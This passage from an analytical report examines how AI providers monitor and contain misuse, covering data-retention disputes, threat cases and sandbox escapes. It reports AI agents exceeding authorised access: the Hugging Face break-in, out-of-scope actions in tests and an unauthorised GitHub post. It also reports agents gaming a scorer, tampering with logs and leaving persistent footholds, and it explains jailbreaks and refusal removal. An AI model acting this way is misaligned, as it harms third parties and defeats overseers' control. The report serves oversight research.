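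Even if the assumption holds, the provider will accuse some innocent people. Suppose the service has a million users, and all 100 misusers among them produce the pattern. With a threshold of sixty requests, about 18 ordinary users produce it too. With a threshold of thirty, about 4,200 do, so banning everyone flagged would remove 42 ordinary users for every misuser. The probability that a flagged user is a misuser also depends on how rare misuse is. If only one user in a million is a misuser, that probability is just 5% at the sixty-request threshold. A pattern of this kind therefore justifies reviewing an account, but often isn't enough to justify closing it.

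Linking prompts also helps against attackers who keep retrying. Anthropic's help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of passing the classifier (an invented figure), 300 attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. But a provider that counts failed attempts by account would easily notice 299 failures from one account.

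A provider could do this arithmetic without storing the text, by scoring each request, deleting it and keeping a running total. But the total can't show how two harmless-looking questions fit together, as in Houze's example. It also can't show whether sixty flags come from sixty different attempts at misuse or from one ordinary project. A reviewer therefore needs the text at least as much to clear an innocent user as to confirm misuse.

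Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over that time. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much raw content they need besides the signals. That disagreement became public in the summer of 2026.

### The dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode earlier agreements with businesses that had zero data retention. These businesses could keep zero data retention for older models, but had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use the new ones. The rule made no difference to people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their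 conversations.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log would record their access. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that flagged content can stay on file for up to two years.

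Many regulated firms understood the security argument but still could not use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that trusting Anthropic with their data meant notifying their customers, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on sensitive material. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have logged its unpublished questions. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

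OpenAI did not follow suit. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep offering ZDR and previewed *Private Safety Processing* (PSP), in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI a brief signal instead of the text. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning to soften its rule.

In September, at about the same time as Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced its alternative, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS), which will let businesses keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design EFS, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention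 (ZDR).

EFS changes where the data is stored, but the monitoring continues. Sources disagree on whether the 30-day minimum will also remain. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that it will, whereas The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. This affects what the system can detect, since a customer that deleted its records every week would leave only a week of history to search. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has not said how long a period the system analyses at once, nor argued that 30 days is the right length.

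### Two ways to monitor without reading

Both designs aim to detect misuse across many requests without letting the provider's staff read the text.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | The customer under ZDR; in another version, OpenAI | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer, in both versions announced in August | The customer, if it chooses this option |
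| What does the provider see? | The type and severity of an alert, but no text | Its software analyses the text, but its staff don't have to see it |
| Who reviews a flag? | The customer investigates; OpenAI decides from the signal whether to act | The customer's own staff |
| Who can cut off access? | OpenAI | Not specified in the announcement |

The last two rows matter most for control because there are two quite different kinds of misuse to catch. In one, a criminal steals a customer's API key and uses it to attack the customer or others. The customer is then a victim and wants to know, so it makes sense to send the flag straight to its security team, which can cancel the key and is already allowed to read the data.

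In the other case, the misuser is someone with authority inside the customer's organisation, so a flag sent only to that organisation may reach the person it concerns. PSP handles this better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it. EFS would need some way for Anthropic to learn of a serious flag that the customer ignores, and the announcement does not describe one.

Under the temporary ZDR arrangement, Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and can withdraw the arrangement if it sees misuse. These customers probably also pose less risk than users of the public service, because both companies offer these arrangements only to businesses they consider eligible, and a large bank, for example, has more to lose from a ban than someone with a free account.

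OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) offer also has conditions. After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer. In one version, it then keeps the text in encrypted logs on servers it manages, and nobody reviews the text unless the law requires it. A stricter version, *Safety Retention*, applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can then keep text that its classifiers flag, and staff can read it. OpenAI trusts customers by default and adds retention for selected ones, whereas Anthropic's June rule started with retention for everyone.

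By November 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation gave the requirements for using PSP with ZDR, including customer-controlled storage, and referred to a technical white paper. Anthropic was further behind. In late November, it still said that EFS would roll out in phases from the autumn, with ZDR available in the meantime for eligible customers' internal applications. When both systems were new, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* criticised the companies for not explaining how their software would read data they claimed not to see, and noted that neither had published an independent audit.

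In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, describes technologies that could help. *Confidential computing* runs software in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't inspect. *Remote attestation* lets an outsider verify which software is running there. A bank could then check for itself that the monitoring program is the approved one. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a provider needs to change its detectors quickly as attackers adapt, and each change gives the customer a new program to trust.

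### What the logs have caught

Anthropic's September threat report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some cases indicate how long a misuser could keep working.

| Case | What Anthropic found | Known duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking hacktivist | Attacks on European parties, media and think-tanks; theft of about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform | A month, entirely on stolen API keys | Activity disrupted |
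| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Large-scale data theft, partly with API keys stolen from victims | About three weeks on one stolen key | Accounts banned; authorities, industry partners and victims informed |
| Freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of armed drones | From mid-May 2026, so at most about three and a half months | Accounts banned; findings used to improve safeguards |
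| Weapons cell in Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Long enough to test-fire a rocket, apparently without success | Accounts banned; threat information shared |

Logs that lead to a ban after three weeks or a month can't stop an attacker who steals a company's data in hours, although they may prevent the next theft and help to warn the victims. In one ShinyHunters break-in, about three hours passed between the use of a stolen developer token and full control of the victim's cloud systems. Part of the delay in banning the hacktivist arose because the hacktivist rotated between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the legitimate owners.

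An Iranian case supports the argument for linking requests. The user worked through free accounts in 16 single-person organisations and built spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them across smaller sessions. The Yemeni group also split its work so that no single session revealed its full purpose.

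Providers can also use logs to see how attackers' methods spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude to carry out attacks with a high degree of autonomy. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A company without records across accounts would have had difficulty noticing this.

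Anthropic has also disclosed that people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned the accounts, reported them and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. The article does not report how long the activity had lasted or how much the users had learned, so the case shows that a provider can find and stop such work, but not that it does so early enough.

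These cases are weaker evidence for the June retention rule than for logging in general. Except in one distillation case, the misuse in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the rule applies only to Mythos-class models. The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's August risk report. As ai.rud.is recounts, the company had seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Businesses with ZDR can suffer this kind of attack too, so they could gain as well as lose from the rule. But "several" doesn't establish how often this happens, and Anthropic has an interest in defending its policy.

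Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the published cases, because they leave out undetected misuse. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable and novel rather than typical. The durations have a similar bias, since campaigns that nobody has found can't raise the average. The logs also don't help with activity that no monitor covers.

A ban also ends only the part of a project that depends on the provider. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude. The researcher in China was running another model on an internal network alongside Claude. Criminals who lose one stolen key can now buy another on the market for them.

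### Objections to keeping the text

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises the basic privacy objection that "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different promises. Wherever the text is stored, software has to decrypt it to scan it. The provider writes that software and chooses what it looks for, so a future version could look for more without any change to the storage. Neither company has published its exact criteria.

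Still, even under ZDR, the provider's computers have to process the text for the model to answer. The added risk comes from keeping the text longer and using it for another purpose. Customers who manage their own encryption keys also have a partial check. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer's cloud provider records every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The customer can see when Anthropic used the key, but not what its software searched for. An independent audit would be a stronger check.

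Law firms, banks and drug companies have a narrower objection about confidentiality. Rules may restrict who can read privileged legal documents, inside information about companies or reports on drug safety, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to see them. EFS answers this objection well by leaving the review to the customer's own staff. Those staff then have to do the work, as Help Net Security points out, and the customer has to pay for storing the data. A small company may lack the security team that a large bank already has to watch for insider threats, and flags give no protection if nobody reads them.

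A store of prompts is also a target for theft because it can contain source code, business plans and medical records. An attacker who gets into it may learn more than from any single system it describes. Courts can also demand stored prompts. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that zero data retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

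A 30-day retention limit leaves less to steal, and storing logs with each customer avoids keeping everyone's secrets in one place. But an intruder who takes over a customer's cloud account, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, might still reach the prompts stored there. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a case against the AI company.

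The last objection is that logging may deter lawful users. People whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as malware analysts and virologists, will accumulate suspicious patterns. If they know that a record exists, they may avoid legitimate questions, and a count of bans would not show this. But a provider without logs has more reason to block doubtful requests immediately, as OpenAI already does with some cybersecurity requests from zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers.

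Appeals are difficult under either design. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that OpenAI gave few details about how PSP would handle false positives. OpenAI sees an alert's type and severity, which is enough to suspend an account but not to tell whether the alert was right. The customer can look up the requests in its own records and choose to share them. A wrongly flagged law firm may therefore have to show OpenAI the documents it adopted zero data retention to protect.

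## Where do a provider's controls fail to bind?

A provider's classifiers, access tiers and logs work only on traffic that passes through them. A company's own staff can run a model without them, and they can't distinguish a customer from a thief using the customer's key. In the most serious incidents of 2026, models broke out of tests and training runs, where the public product's safeguards were absent, often on purpose.

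### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, an exploit-writing test, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it runs the test without its production classifiers, to measure the most a model can do. The agents also lacked the system prompts and action reviews used in its products. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

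Without those layers, safety depended on the *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running code. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could fetch software from an internal package server. They found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board to share what they had found with agents working on separate tasks.

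METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and involved about 700 agents. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

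The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find answers there. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

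Flaws in the test made this behaviour more likely. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had missed several earlier signals. The company's own timeline includes these:

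| Date | What staff or security tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaws; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
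| 19 July | Unusual activity by the package server's accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The last alert led to a full response, but the break-in had ended six days earlier. The evidence for the earlier signals comes almost entirely from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The outside review therefore covers how the agents behaved during the attack, but not why staff let the tests continue in June.

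### Would the public safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have detected the incident. Its classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. In a new test, Codex's system prompt and harness reduced the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt that OpenAI examined. OpenAI describes the last two results as preliminary.

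The classifier result is the least useful for preventing a repeat. ExploitGym tasks require attacks, so a classifier that blocks attacks also blocks the test. Anyone who wants to measure raw hacking ability has to turn that classifier off and rely on isolation.

A restrictive system prompt and Auto-review could stay on during many tests, though they might lower the scores. But even a hundredfold reduction in the number of agents that join an attack can be too small when many run at once. If the Codex wrapper had cut participation in the July attack from 700 agents to seven, those seven might still have been enough, because it took only one agent to find the 14 tokens and share them with the rest.

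Auto-review would also have had to stop the actions, not just flag them. OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers but does not require everyone to use it, so some production users lack it too. The main faults were therefore weak isolation and a slow response to the early alerts. The production wrapper would have made the attack less likely, but OpenAI's evidence does not show that it would have prevented the attack.

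### Breaches in other tests

Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, after OpenAI's. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were running without the public version's cybersecurity filters. A contractor's test environment should have kept them off the internet, but it was misconfigured.

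There were three incidents in 141,006 runs, but a useful failure rate would count only the runs in which the model could reach the internet, since it couldn't break into an outside company without that access.

Anthropic's public classifiers would probably have interfered with these attacks, since the company found that they stopped Fable 5 from making progress on offensive hacking tasks. But they would also have blocked the authorised parts of the tests. A closed network would have protected the three organisations without affecting the measurement, so the main fault was the failure to isolate the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company was still investigating how far the models understood that the systems were real.

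AISI's failure was of a different kind, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off their cybersecurity safeguards. Diario TI reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the authorised scope, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but comparing models fairly would also require the number of runs for each. In one case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to influence a person responsible for the project. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

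The agents were meant to be online, so no sandbox had failed. AISI lacked a control that checked each action against the authorised scope and stopped any that fell outside it. A production classifier might have blocked the malicious code, but some customers don't have the full set of classifiers either. A security firm with Red Team Access uses Mythos with looser safeguards and may use it on live systems. AISI's result is therefore the most relevant of these cases for such customers, though Anthropic still applies some classifiers to them. AISI later saw similar behaviour from GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests.

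### Training and internal use

Developers improve their models with *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. During RL, the weights are still changing and the model may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI acknowledges that such research often runs without the safeguards it applies to customers.

A gap in isolation can affect how a model behaves later. During the weeks when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In another training task, an agent broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the research model.

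In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes after July. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Once a model is trained, staff often use it for months before the public does. They can connect it to the internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's internal systems, according to IT之家's account of OpenAI's policy. An internal agent may therefore be less restricted than a customer's agent and have access to more valuable systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private but got onto the internet without permission and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the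 model, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. The public did not hear about the incident for at least ten weeks.

Transformer also warns about people inside the companies. Evaluators often use "helpful-only" models, which lack the refusals trained into public versions. A malicious employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, could misuse such a model without going through the customer account check.

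The law puts little pressure on companies to control internal use. When Transformer published its article in July, California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier AI safety in effect. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report to the state, but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in the article, argued that the Hugging Face break-in would not count as a reportable incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

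### An account is not a person

A thief who uses a stolen API key passes the provider's account check and gets the owner's permissions, including any access tier that loosens the safeguards. Strict identity checks at sign-up don't help, because the real owner passed them. This is how the hacktivist in Anthropic's September threat report could work for a month entirely on stolen keys, and banning the account would have punished the victim of the theft.

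The agents in the July incident exploited the same weakness at Hugging Face. Requests made with the 14 tokens they found would have appeared to come from 14 ordinary users. OpenAI had a similar problem with its own package server. Many research jobs shared one credential by design, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the credential alone which agent had made a request.

Closing one account may not stop a user who has other false accounts. If Anthropic had closed one of the Iranian spyware developer's 16 single-person organisations without connecting it to the rest, 15 would have remained. To link such accounts, a provider needs some shared trace, such as a payment method or network address, and a careful user may leave very few.

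Stolen keys are traded, but someone with a legitimate account could also sell access to it, so that one account carries requests from many strangers. The provider's records would then mix harmless and harmful users, making patterns harder to interpret, and a ban would remove them all. Anthropic's rules for approved security firms address part of this risk by forbidding the firms' clients to prompt the model, but Anthropic can act on a breach only if it notices it.

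In all these cases, the provider cannot reliably tell who is using the account at that moment. Account metadata can suggest who it is but not prove it.

### Work that nobody sees whole

When a user splits a harmful project into harmless-looking parts, a provider can link the sessions and accounts only if all the work passes through its own service. A researcher in China who built radar-jamming software also ran another model on an internal network, so Anthropic could see and stop only the part done with Claude. Even with perfect records, providers would have to compare them to link the parts, and a locally run model may leave no record with any provider.

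Separate companies can be slow to connect their evidence about an incident. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files left by its agents and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same event.

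Other companies had seen even less of it. The agents had stored files in an account on one outside service and used a customer's application on another as a relay. Neither service would have had much reason to suspect a break-in at Hugging Face. Similarly, the provider of the chatbot that OpenAI's model contacted in September may have seen only another question from a user.

### Beaten classifiers and copied models

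Determined users can sometimes defeat a safeguard. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to prevent every *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on many kinds of request, so it tries to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

A classifier can also become inadequate as models grow more capable. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the general release of new frontier models to improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

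Distillation can move a capability out of the provider's control. A developer who trains a new model on another model's answers may give it some of the original's skill in programming or reasoning, but the new model won't have the provider's classifiers, account checks or logs. It will also keep working if the provider later bans the developer.

Safeguards against dangerous topics do little to prevent distillation, since answers to ordinary programming questions are useful training material. Fable 5's separate distillation classifier limits what a developer can copy from Fable, but the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is also a strong model to learn from. Providers also hide most of their models' private reasoning, which is some of the most useful material for training a copy.

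Anthropic alleges "large-scale attempts" to extract Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. Its Fable 5 announcement gives no number of accounts or requests, so the claim is hard to check or to compare with other companies' experience. Even a high number of requests would not prove copying, because a company that runs thousands of programming tasks through a model might be copying it, testing it or using it, and the prompts could look much the same.

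It is also hard to tell how much of a rival's performance comes from copying, because the rival may have good researchers, its own data and plenty of computing power. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. But the safety concern doesn't depend on that answer. If the copied model is dangerous and its developer publishes the weights, other people can remove any safeguards it has.

### Tools on the customer's side

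When a customer runs its own harness, the provider sees only the model's requests to use tools and whatever results the harness sends back. A command to start a script may look harmless in the provider's log even if the script deletes a database or sends files to another company. The customer also decides whether the agent can access one test folder or the whole network.

The provider can advise customers to restrict these permissions, but it often can't enforce the advice. Anthropic's three breaches show the same difficulty, although they happened during testing. Anthropic's models had internet access because of an error in a network that the contractor controlled.

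Programs that a model starts can also keep running after the model has stopped. During the July attack, agents left a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Cutting off the model would have stopped the agents from sending new instructions, but the script would have kept running until someone removed it.

OpenAI found similar leftovers in its own systems. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model recovered key material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. When OpenAI began cleaning up the next day, it had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Stopping a model doesn't remove the programs, accounts and keys it left behind, so someone with control of the affected machines also has to find them.

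### What the companies have repaired

Both companies responded to the summer's incidents by adding a control that can stop an agent before or soon after it leaves its test environment. Anthropic's is a classifier that screens for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had resumed external tests after a pause of several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

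Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced safeguards to adopt common rules. Diario TI lists them: keep the environment offline by default, check the configuration before each test, define the permitted actions and monitor the model in real time. The configuration check most directly addresses the cause of the three breaches. AISI's agents needed internet access, so defining permitted actions and monitoring the model in real time matter more for tests like theirs.

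OpenAI began with broader monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each token. They send possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running a model.

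The new rule reverses the default that failed on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. But it works only if people follow it, including when a pause would delay an important training run.

OpenAI then built a faster way to stop the models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that software running a model for research must get permission from a central service called Control Room before the model produces an answer. If staff or a monitoring system withdraws permission, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop until it recovers. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

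Together, OpenAI's targets allow about an hour between the first sign of a serious problem and stopping the model's output. In July, the agents took up to 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems after their first commands there. An hour would have been soon enough then, but a faster attack might not leave that much time.

OpenAI decided in October to train its frontier models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had kept a few connections after July for tasks such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents search these connections for weaknesses, and the agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one. OpenAI has patched the flaws, tightened the network and told the vendors.

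OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes these repairs in a wider plan with four layers: aligned models, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during research. Once staff use a model for real work, it needs access to real systems, so the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. Their recommendations include storing records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them. This would help investigators, especially as agents tried to tamper with logs in July.

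The best evidence for the new monitoring comes from the September escape. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July records through the new system, which raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI built the system already knowing what had happened in July, whereas the September incident was live and new to the system's designers.

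The same incident is evidence against the sandbox, which had failed again after two months of repairs. To show that containment has improved, OpenAI could repeat its automated search for weaknesses with at least as much computing power and publish how many new routes the agents find. To check the monitoring, testers could stage escapes without telling the staff on duty, then report how many the system missed, how many false alarms it raised and how long the agents kept working.

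A period without incidents, especially a short one, would be weaker evidence. If each test has the same independent probability *p* of an unauthorised action, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. If AISI repeated its 122 runs with new controls and saw no unauthorised actions, the true rate could still be about 2.4%. To lower the limit to 1%, it would need about 300 clean runs under similar conditions.

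Outsiders also need enough access to check the companies' figures. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

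Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, considers the assessors' access too narrow. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes her objections that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Her objection matters especially for the July incident, because staff had seen the warning signs and the failure lay partly in what they told one another.

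Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", according to Johnson. It has also limited internal use of a new frontier model while it strengthens its monitoring. At OpenAI, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. This is the closest of the planned assessments to an independent test of the repairs made since July.

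## Which controls survive when the model runs on the user's own hardware?

A provider can ban an account, retrain a classifier or stop a model within seconds only if the model runs on servers the provider controls. Downloaded weights do not come with the developer's account checks, classifiers, logs or fallback. The only safeguards in the file are those trained into the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers release advanced open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. If a later test reveals a dangerous skill, the developer can take down its own download page, but other people's copies will keep working.

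How much of the wrapper remains depends on who runs the weights:

| Layer | A company hosts the weights for customers | An organisation runs them for its own staff | An individual runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | The host's, for as long as the customer stays | The organisation's own logins and permissions | None |
| Classifiers | Whatever the host installs | Whatever the organisation installs | None, unless the user wants them |
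| Log | The host's | The organisation's | Only what the user chooses to keep |
| Fallback | The host can offer one | The organisation can build one | The user can build one but has little reason to |
| Refusals learned in training | Present, if the host serves the original weights | Present, until someone in the organisation changes the weights | Present, until the user changes the weights |
| Withdrawal of the model | The host can stop serving it | The organisation can delete its copies | Only the user can delete it |

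A company that hosts open weights can apply most of the controls that Anthropic or OpenAI apply, but only to customers who stay.

Most customers probably choose these models for ordinary commercial reasons. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open-weight models in production, and that these models cost 60–90% less to run than American ones.

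Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, it could have added a classifier for everyone who used its service. A classifier added after publication would cover only Moonshot's own service, not copies of the model run elsewhere.

### Removing a model's refusals

Developers train most models to refuse some harmful requests, and this training is part of the weights, so it survives the download. It changes which requests the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes refusals as a thin layer of behaviour that sits on top of that knowledge and that anyone with the weights can strip away.

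Removing the refusals takes away the last safeguard and leaves raw capability much the same, so effective capability becomes whatever the user's harness and hardware allow. An ordinary benchmark may not reveal the change, because a model without refusals can perform its usual tasks just as well.

Models modified to remove their refusals have spread quickly. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report carried by WXXI News, found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 under the same search term. Removing refusals once required an expert but has become much easier, and many users can instead download a copy that someone else has modified.

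These counts give a rough idea of how many modified models are available, but little idea of how much people use them. Several entries may be versions of one original model, and an entry may have thousands of users or none. The search also misses models that people modified by other methods or uploaded without the usual label.

Nobody has good figures for misuse of locally run models, because their developers receive no record of what people ask them. NPR had to rely on anecdotes, such as one about a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The provider of a hosted model might have been able to check that claim against its logs.

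People also have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its forensic work. According to *NVIDIA Establishes Open Secure AI Alliance Following Hugging Face Hack*, Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The work was urgent, and applying to an access tier could have taken days or weeks.

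An open-weight model's refusals affect everyone who runs the original weights and doesn't try to change them, including most employees of a company that runs a model for its staff. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by CBS News, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless", which is a fair description of the protection they offer against someone determined to remove them.

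Some models refuse few harmful requests even before users try to remove their safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping government testers with exploits and offensive cyber operations.

### When an organisation runs the weights

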